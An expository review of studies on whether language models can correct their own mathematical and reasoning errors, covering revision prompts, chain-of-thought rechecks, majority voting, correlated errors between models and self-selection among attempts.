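Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues had set up their experiment badly. They objected to the prompt's wording, because telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some and makes the model more likely to change a right answer. They also objected to the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a higher temperature would randomly flip some of the model's verdicts on its own answers.

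They were right that the prompt's wording matters. In their test on GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.5% with the "find problems" prompt but rose to 95.0% with a neutral one. Yang and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B lost accuracy on GSM8K when asked "Are you sure?"

The evidence for a gain is much weaker. With the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 got four more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right and Mistral 7B got 15 more, while GPT-4's half-point gain was one problem out of 200. Averaged over six sets of questions, four models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues found a much larger gain for Qwen2.5 14B, which rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But something had probably gone wrong with its first answers, because the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 85.2% on its own first answers, and even the "find problems" prompt raised the 14B model's score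 to 86.2%.

Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent accuracy from falling in Huang and colleagues' experiments either. They used it for two models, and after two rounds of review GPT-4 Turbo had fallen from 91.5% to 90.0% and Llama 2 70B from 62.0% to 36.5%. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, it got one fewer problem right out of 200. A neutral prompt seems to remove most of the harm, at least for strong models, without adding much benefit.

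Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers many more models. In a comparison of five prompts on yes-or-no reading questions, the neutral prompt did the least damage, but all five lowered average accuracy across 11 models. On GSM8K, revision raised accuracy for 16 of 28 models, lowered it for 10 and left two unchanged. For three of the models, Zhang gives the counts from which one can work out both rates, and how high the repair rate had to be:

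| Model | Accuracy before | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Repairs needed to break even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 31.3% | 92.2% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus reviewed its answers the most carefully of the three models but was the only one to lose accuracy. It changed 31 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers.

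The large gain in the first row should not count for much. Llama 3.1 8B normally scores far above 17% on grade-school problems, and many other first scores in the study are just as odd (Qwen2.5 72B got 40.9%). Some runs had tight length limits, and about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts hit the limit before the model had finished reasoning. A second pass may therefore help by giving the model more room or another chance to format its answer correctly, rather than by helping it notice a mistake.

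The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models at temperature zero in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was SAT, in which a model sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 20% of its wrong answers.

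Here too, the first prompts may have been too weak. For the short-answer questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the later prompts asked about its reasoning. For SAT, only the review prompt told the model to check each clause. Some of the gain might have appeared in the first answers if the first prompts had asked for the same work.

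The difference between the tasks is still plausible, and it matters for mathematics. A model can check a claimed root by substituting it back into the equation, much as it can check a SAT answer. But to review a proof, it has to judge every step, and if it mistook a false statement for a well-known theorem while writing, it may well do so again while reviewing.

### Restarting from the first wrong step

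Samanta and colleagues looked at what happens when a model acts on its own verdicts. Their eight open models caught more wrong answers under stricter rules but also flagged more right ones, and the damage carried over into the revisions:

| Revise the answer if | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| a single check objects | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| any of nine checks objects | 21.4% | 8.1% |
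| most of the nine object | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine object | 6.0% | 3.5% |

If these average rates held in every round, accuracy would settle between 27% and 37%, depending on the rule. Revision would help only a model that started below that level. Making the check stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem, because the rate of repairs rose and fell with the rate of breakages.

The checks also got worse at recognizing right answers as the rounds went on. This is partly because accepted answers leave the loop, so later rounds consist of harder problems and answers that the model keeps doubting. When the model eventually accepted an answer, the process had made 2.5% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of the initially wrong ones. When the model judged an answer wrong but then could not find a wrong step in it, the process had made 51.3% of the initially right answers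 wrong. Among problems that used up all their attempts, that figure was 77.4%.

In Samanta and colleagues' remedy, the model writes one reasoning step at a time, each with a clear end. If it judges its answer wrong, it names the first wrong step, and a program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from what is left. If the model can't find a wrong step or runs out of attempts, the program goes back to the original answer.

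Separate steps did help the models locate errors. With them, 60% to 80% of restarts began before the first error, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary solutions, and restarts from error-free text were two to four times as likely to succeed as other restarts. (The researchers relied on three stronger models to locate the first error, and all three agreed only about half the time.) When the researchers used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, the method gained 20 to 40 points. But using the answer key again sets $b$ to zero, and the models often had eight or more attempts.

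Without the key, most of the gain in mathematics came before any correction. These are the numbers of AIME problems, out of 100, that the four largest models got right:

| Model | Ordinary first answer | First answer in separate steps | After correction, no safeguard | After correction, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 | 65 | 46 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 61 | 30 | 63 |
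| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 41 | 38 | 42 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 43 more problems with the full method, and writing in separate steps accounts for 41 of them. That improvement may be partly due to a higher token limit, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, while a solution in separate steps could run to 100 steps of 150 tokens or more. Without the safeguard, correction made GPT-OSS-20B lose half of its right answers. With the safeguard, correction helped three of the models solve one or two more problems each, but Qwen2.5 32B solved six fewer.

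One of the study's examples suggests that even a successful correction may not involve finding the mistake. The model had to work out the number of games in a table tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone else once, there are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers. It first answered 276, based on 8 left-handers with 161 wins and 16 right-handers with 115. Those numbers fit the equations, but 8 left-handers can win at most 156 games, 28 among themselves and 128 against the right-handers.

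The model's review wrongly attributed the error to confusing games won with games played in the first step. The model then started again with the same equations, happened to try 3 left-handers first, and got the correct answer, 36. It never mentioned the limit on wins that rules out 276. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work by resampling rather than by correcting errors.

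## Checking inside a reasoning model's chain of thought

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. A model may reach an answer in its chain of thought, write "Wait, let me check that" and go over the problem again, sometimes several times. These checks could catch mistakes before a user sees them. Researchers mostly study these checks in open models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose full chains of thought they can read.

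### Why models write "wait"

A model can learn to make these checks without anyone writing them for it. In a common form of training, the model writes several chains for the same problem, a program compares their final answers with an answer key, and training makes the chains with correct answers more probable. If chains that include a recheck succeed more often, phrases such as "let me check" become more common. But training rewards the whole chain, so it also reinforces checks that merely repeated a correct calculation.

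Other models learn the habit by training on the chains of existing reasoning models. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in sets of training examples. In five ordinary sets, the median example had none of these words. In two sets of chains from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

Reasoning models sometimes seem to recheck an answer because it differs from their first guess, rather than because they suspect a mistake in the working. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained three models' first guesses by having them answer questions without reasoning. When the models did reason, their chains of thought were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the first guess was furthest from the answer the model later derived than on the other half. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1 derived the right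 answer, 211, but kept rechecking it, apparently because its first guess was about 20. When the researchers deleted the question from a smaller model's context as soon as the model had an answer, the rest of the chain shrank by 31% to 53% and accuracy changed little.

If much of a model's rechecking is prompted by a difference between its derived answer and its first guess, it may miss some confident errors. For example, a model that wrongly guesses "two thirds" for the altered Monty Hall puzzle and then derives the same answer has no such difference to prompt a recheck.

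### What changes after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough count of what these checks do. The researchers collected 3,427 chains from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain and marked every line that gave a candidate answer. People reviewed 426 of these candidates and accepted about 94%. A program compared each candidate with the answer key, and the researchers classified the text between consecutive candidates by its effect on the answer.

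Over 90% of these stretches kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second figure is a share of all the checks, including those of answers that were already right, so comparing the first candidate with the final answer gives a better idea of how many mistakes the checks fixed. The table averages the results for the eight models, and its last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

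| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

The AIME rows are probably the most reliable, since every AIME answer is a whole number. In Math500 and Olympiad Bench, many answers are fractions or formulas, and a program may reject a correct one because of its form. The extraction model put about 6% of candidates in the wrong form, while only 9% of first answers on Math500 counted as wrong. So some of the answers that appear to have been corrected on Math500 may only have been reformatted.

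The checks took up between 17% and 48% of each model's tokens, and they were not concentrated on the harder problems, where they were most needed. Magistral Small, for example, gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per chain on Math500 but only 4.0 on the much harder AIME 2025. The checks still helped somewhat, since Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% when the researchers stopped it at its first answer.

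This method cannot measure checks that happen before the first complete answer. If a model corrects a mistake halfway through a derivation, the correction counts towards the accuracy of the first answer. Kang and colleagues have good evidence that checking a finished answer rarely changes it, but their results don't show how much models gain from checking as they go.

They also tested whether more checking in the training data teaches a model to correct itself. They took chains that had reached the correct answer, cut them off after one to six candidate answers, and trained two small models on each version with the same number of tokens. With Qwen3-8B's chains, training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. In another experiment, they varied the share of training chains that contained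 a real correction from none to all. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed at 5% to 6% for one model and around 4% for the other. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later checks by 0.1.

### Later solutions and changes of approach

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested somewhat larger distilled models and newer Qwen models, is even less encouraging. It compared the first complete solution in each chain with the later ones. Its figures imply that on AIME 2025, later solutions corrected 5% to 8% of wrong first ones, with Qwen3-32B at the top of that range. For every wrong solution corrected, two to four right ones were replaced with wrong ones.

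That last result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found small gains on AIME 2025 for all eight models, including Qwen3-8B, which both teams tested. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong second solution and still return to its first answer at the end.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's chains to alert it to errors it had made early on. During its first solution, the model properly corrected the error 67% of the time. During later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time, and 64% of the time it reworded the faulty step and continued with the same reasoning. Reaching an answer seems to make a model much less likely to abandon the reasoning behind it, even when it is alerted to an error.

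Changing approach mid-chain doesn't look like a reliable way to fix mistakes either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had GPT-4o search more than a million chains, mostly from small models, for places where the model switched strategies. They found such changes in 6.3% of chains. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B was right in 28% of the chains with a change and 66% of those without.

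A model may change its approach mostly when it is stuck, so the changes may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. When the researchers allowed for differences between problems, the accuracy gap for their smallest model shrank from 18 points to 8. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o rarely changed strategy in the same test, and there was no sign that it helped them. Prompting the smallest model to reconsider its finished answer raised its accuracy from 32% to 41%, but it also turned 23% of its right answers wrong. That rate would badly hurt a strong model, because more of its answers are right to begin with.

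### The prompt that repaired 43 of 62 errors

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the content of the checks. They sorted the steps in DeepSeek-R1's chains into 17 types, distinguishing reviewing earlier work from working out why something went wrong. In one of the rarer successes, the model found that the coordinates in a diagram gave a whole triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave the area of one part as 288. It concluded that the diagram used a different scale and started over.

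Most checks the models made after reaching an answer just repeated the earlier reasoning. The checks fixed five wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1, all by changing the format, and none in QwQ, where they turned three right answers wrong.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each chain off after the first wrong answer and added instructions and examples to prompt a fuller reflection on what caused the result, what would have happened otherwise, and how to change the strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62, or 69%.

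The researchers used the answer key to choose cases where the model's answer was wrong. It is unclear whether the prompt also revealed this to the model, because they describe its instructions only in general terms, but asking a model what caused a failure would tell it that there had been one. They report no test of the prompt on right answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the AIME problems in this study right. Even if the prompt corrected 69% of all its wrong answers, accuracy would fall if the prompt also changed more than about 10% of the right answers to wrong ones.

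Some of the 43 repairs may also have come simply from a fresh attempt, but there is no comparison here to test this. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) makes such a comparison, using a system that interrupts a chain when the model's confidence drops. When prompted to reflect, the model reached the right answer in 65.8% of the interrupted chains, compared with 35.4% when it just went back one sentence and tried again. Reflection therefore seems to help, though retrying alone achieved more than half that success rate. Because this kind of trigger depends on low confidence, it would tend to miss confident errors.

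The newer MiniMax-M2 shows some sign of progress. Chen and colleagues found that it reviewed its earlier work more often in successful chains than in failed ones, which was not true of DeepSeek-R1. It still rarely worked out the cause of a mistake.

### Errors that researchers insert

Models can look much better at correcting themselves when somebody else has planted the error. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed something in that text, such as a decimal point, an operation or a key phrase, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered version itself. These are the results for four of the models:

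| Model | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, inserted error | MATH-500, no inserted error | MATH-500, inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely from the inserted errors, and Llama 3.3 70B often recovered too, even though it is not a reasoning model. These results are hard to reconcile with the low repair rates above unless inserted errors are easier to catch, and there are good reasons to think they are.

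Many of the inserted errors contradict other text in the model's context. In one GSM8K problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the calculation for a sentence, then cited the problem's figure of 1.2 and corrected the error, which only required comparing two numbers.

An inserted error is also usually one the model was unlikely to make. If a researcher inserts 418 in the earlier example of 17 × 24, the model will probably get 408 when it recalculates. But if a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer, as it might with the altered Monty Hall puzzle, it will probably repeat it. Such errors are confident in the sense that the model's attempts agree, and random slips don't represent them well. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they inserted may have been too easy, and suggest inserting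 wrong continuations to which the model itself assigns a high probability.

Tsui tested whether it matters who appears to have made the error. The same error appeared either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and the comparison gave a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

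Fourteen models without reasoning training corrected errors in their own text only about a third as often as the same errors in a user's message, an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of it. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning mode off from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning on. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix these errors. However, every test case contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

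The results were different when Tsui used errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When these errors were shown to the same model as if a user had written them, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the errors as a user's therefore did not help with most of them. Some of the uncaught errors may reflect missing knowledge, and others may be errors the model would make again.

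### Stated confidence

A check that doesn't change a wrong answer could still be useful if it made the model less confident in that answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions mostly tested knowledge and science, with only a little abstract algebra, so the results may not carry over to mathematics. On the harder sets, the models were generally overconfident, often giving wrong answers a confidence of 85% or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall.

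Longer reasoning improved calibration when it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points and cut calibration error by an average of 5.5 points across Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration got worse.

The researchers also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average stated confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence in these wrong answers rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

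Asking for a separate inspection had mixed effects. In a new session, a model received the earlier reasoning and gave its confidence in the answer, without being allowed to change it. A neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average, while a request to find flaws improved it on the hardest questions. In one example, a model had dated an artwork's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence. After listing the guesses in its own reasoning, it lowered that to 20%. (The right answer was 1969.)

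Inspecting the chain of thought improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Even the improvements are weak evidence that the models found their errors, because an overconfident model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. To establish that inspection exposes confident errors, Mei and colleagues would need to show that confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right answers that started with the same confidence.

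## Choosing among several attempts

A program can have a model solve the same problem several times and choose among the results, instead of checking one answer. The simplest way to choose is majority voting, in which the program groups equivalent final answers (so that 0.5 and 1/2 count together) and returns the answer from the largest group. Researchers also call this self-consistency when one model makes all the attempts. No model has to judge whether an answer is right. Voting is hard to apply to proofs, since two attempts rarely produce the same proof.

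### How voting raises accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five attempts is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The vote is right if at least three attempts are right, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5\approx 0.346+0.259+0.078=0.683.$$

Voting among five attempts therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, and 25 votes would raise it to 85%. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy to 32% with five votes and 15% with 25. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out for juries in 1785.

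Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and this helps the right one. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts and gives each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. With ties broken at random, five votes raise its accuracy to 55%, although five votes lowered it to 32% when all the wrong attempts agreed. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a model is right with probability $p$ and spreads its wrong attempts evenly over $M-1$ wrong answers, then the right answer beats any one rival in a share

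$$p'=\frac{p(M-1)}{pM-2p+1}$$

of the attempts that give one or the other. Here $p'$ is 73%, so the right answer has a clear lead even though most attempts are wrong.

The gains from voting can be large. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had small models answer grade-school problems from GSM8K. A vote of five raised Qwen2.5 7B from 87.1% to 94.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 73.9% to 87.3%. Some of the failures that voting removes may have little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5 32B averaged only 75.7% on single attempts, well below the 7B model, but reached 94.3% by vote. Perhaps many of its single attempts failed because of their format.

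### When a wrong answer is the most likely one

Choi and colleagues also proved a theorem about when voting succeeds. Suppose there are $K$ possible answers, and let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If $\Delta$ is positive and the number of votes $N$ is greater than $K/\Delta^2$, then

$$P(\text{the right answer loses the vote})\ \le\ e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}.$$

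This limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. In the example with four wrong answers, $K=5$ and $\Delta=0.25$, so the theorem applies from 81 votes and guarantees 89% accuracy at 500. The true accuracy is far higher. The useful part of the theorem is its condition that the right answer only has to be more likely than every other answer, even if most attempts are wrong.

The same bound applies to the model's most likely answer whether or not that answer is correct, so if it is wrong, more votes make it more certain to win. Suppose a model wrongly answers "two thirds" in 95% of its attempts at the altered Monty Hall puzzle, in which the host opens a door at random. A single attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, but a vote among five attempts has only about a 1 in 860 chance.

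This is the main reason voting removes scattered slips but leaves confident errors, at least those on which the attempts agree. Voting discards a slip that occurs in one attempt out of ten, but it selects a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them it is right in 90% of its attempts, and on the other 40 in 15%, so its average is 60%. Five votes raise that to only 60.6%, compared with 68% if it were right in 60% of its attempts on every question, as before. Voting raises accuracy on the 60 easier questions from 90% to 99% but lowers it on the other 40 from 15% to 3%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026).

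Real problems vary at least this much. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) counts the right answers in 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024. On three problems, no attempt was right. On nine others, between 1 and 13 attempts were right, so whether the right answer won the vote depended on how widely the wrong answers were scattered. Three of those nine had only three right attempts each, so a wrong answer that came up four times would have outvoted the right one.

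### The effective number of independent voters

In the example with 100 questions, the attempts at any one question are independent, but across the whole set they tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others. The correlation $r$ measures this tendency. It is 0 when the attempts' errors are unrelated, 1 when the attempts are always right or wrong together, and 0.56 in this example.

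Correlation makes the result of a vote less stable. If $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$, the share of them that are right has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr),$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For independent voters the variance is just $p(1-p)/n$. The effective number of independent voters is the size of the independent group that would have the same variance as the correlated one:

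$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If the correlation between voters is $r$, three voters are worth $3/(1+2r)$ independent voters, which is three at $r=0$, 1.5 at $r=0.5$ and one at $r=1$. A group of any size is worth at most $1/r$ independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent voters.

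A vote with a low effective number can still be right. *Odds Law* proves that, with two possible answers, a correlated group still converges on the truth if no shared cause pushes its members' chance of being right below one half. The lasting harm comes from questions where a shared cause does. A group with an effective number of two might do well on most of a test and still have no chance of correcting a particular confident error.

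### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Votes from different models are not fully independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

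Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. The questions may explain some of the agreement among accurate models. These models miss fewer easy questions, so a larger share of their errors will fall on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Without this correction, accurate models would look alike just because they are often right: two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure, a version of Cohen's kappa, compares the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns, with the chance for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The researchers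 sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even within individual subjects. Harder questions made only a slight difference.

These were multiple-choice tests, where a few wrong options attract all the errors. Problems with open answers leave more room to disagree, and there are some numbers for mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors correlate within one model, among three Qwen models of different sizes, and among four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). These are the averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, with the effective numbers that follow from them:

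| Voters | Correlation $r$ | Three voters are worth | Most that any number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated | 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Models from one family | 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Models from different developers | 0.48 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

By this measure, a change of developer adds surprisingly little. But the correlation only records whether two models both got a problem wrong. It treats them the same whether they gave one wrong answer or two different ones, and for a vote that difference is decisive. Liu therefore also counted how often all four models gave the same wrong answer:

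| Problem set | Vote of four models wrong | All four agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 43.3% | 0% |

On competition problems, the four models were often wrong but rarely all in the same way, so disagreement between them was a useful warning. All four agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and when they did, they were right 99.5% of the time. But on GSM8K, the models were unanimous in about half of the vote's errors. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key or the grading. When Liu inspected six unanimous errors on graduate-level science questions, two were right answers in a form that the grading program had not recognized. In one of the real errors, all four models counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle where the answer key had 3,536. Their answer was too low by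 a factor of √2, which looks more like a shared assumption than four separate slips.

None of these counts measures how sure each model was. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closer, again with science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it consistently. But they shared only 12 errors, so the overlap could be chance. In mathematics, *ReverseMath* (2026) examines cases where models solve a problem but fail a reversed version that starts from the answer. It reports that these failures overlap more among models from the same family than among models from different families.

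A mixed group can still beat repeated attempts by one model. On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 attempts by Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%, while one attempt by each of Liu's four models scored 70.0%. Part of that gain came from adding stronger models, since the group scored higher (77%) without Qwen. When the comparison allowed for each model's accuracy, mixing models added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

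### Letting the model choose its own best answer

When the right answer is among the samples but a wrong answer is more common, a vote misses it, while a model that could recognize it would choose it. The selection gap measures how much a perfect judge would improve on a selection method. It is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share on which the method picks a right answer.

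*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) measured this gap on 86 AIME problems with eight samples each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Its choices recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that single attempts were right about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement. Voting did not close the gap either.

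Jain also had other models choose among the attempts. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another developer raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences amount to three problems and two problems, respectively, which is too few to establish that a checker must be at least as capable as the writer. Jain's other conclusion, that the gap widens as models improve, is based on a comparison of two models.

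The scores are also very low for 2026. Guan and Du (2026) report in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% on 150 AIME problems with a simple vote among eight attempts. Jain's models probably did little reasoning before they answered, and perhaps little before they chose, so the gap may be a different size in the settings people use for hard problems.

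Liu's experiments support the basic finding, though with another model that scored low. Qwen3-235B rated each of its own 12 solutions from 0 to 10, and the program took the highest-rated one:

| Problem set | Vote over the 12 | Own highest rating | Choice by four models | Right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
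| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |

Choosing by the model's own ratings never worked better than a plain vote. In the fourth column, Qwen and three other models each solved the problem without seeing the 12 solutions, and the program chose the solution whose answer had the most support. This worked better on every set, probably because the other models added knowledge that Qwen lacked.

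A model may choose poorly among its own attempts partly because it more readily accepts arguments written in its own style. In the Hard2Verify tests, Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of its own correct solutions but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to produce better solutions did not make it correspondingly better at judging them.

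Guan and Du, however, got much better results by having models compare solutions in pairs. Eight solutions enter a knockout tournament. In each match, a model compares two solutions using five prompts, each about a particular quality, such as general correctness or the handling of edge cases. The solution with more votes advances. The model judges each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a solution because of its position.

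Comparing solutions can expose a mistake that is easy to miss in a single one. One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixed the position of the 7 and gave the 8 arrangements it found as the answer. Another also found 8, but multiplied by the seven possible positions of the 7 to get 56, which is correct. The two solutions differ only in that last step, and 56 was preferred with four of the five prompts.

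When GPT-5-mini judged its own eight AIME solutions in this way, it scored 64.7%, compared with 53.3% by vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, going from 88.0% to 90.0%. Weaker judges also helped a stronger writer, contrary to Jain's result. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, GPT-5.2 went from 66.0% by vote to 82.7%.

Most of that last gain came from the five specific prompts rather than the tournament format. When the researchers replaced those prompts with five repeats of "which solution is better?", GPT-5.2 reached only 69.3%. When they kept the specific prompts but had the judge approve or reject each solution separately, the model reached 78.0%. So Jain and Liu may have found self-selection weak partly because of how they asked the model to choose. The tournament also takes a lot of computation, at 70 comparisons per problem, and each comparison gives the judge another chance to work out the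 answer for itself.

A tournament can select a right answer that a majority vote would reject. In matches between a right and a wrong AIME solution by GPT-5.2, the judges favoured the right one 85.6% of the time. If that rate held in every match, a single right solution among eight would win its three matches with probability $0.856^3\approx 63\%$, even if the other seven agreed on one wrong answer. The rate probably would not hold in that case, because a wrong answer that a model gives seven times out of eight may well also convince a judge from the same model family. Neither Jain nor Guan and Du report how often a judge overturned such a majority, the figure that matters most for confident errors.

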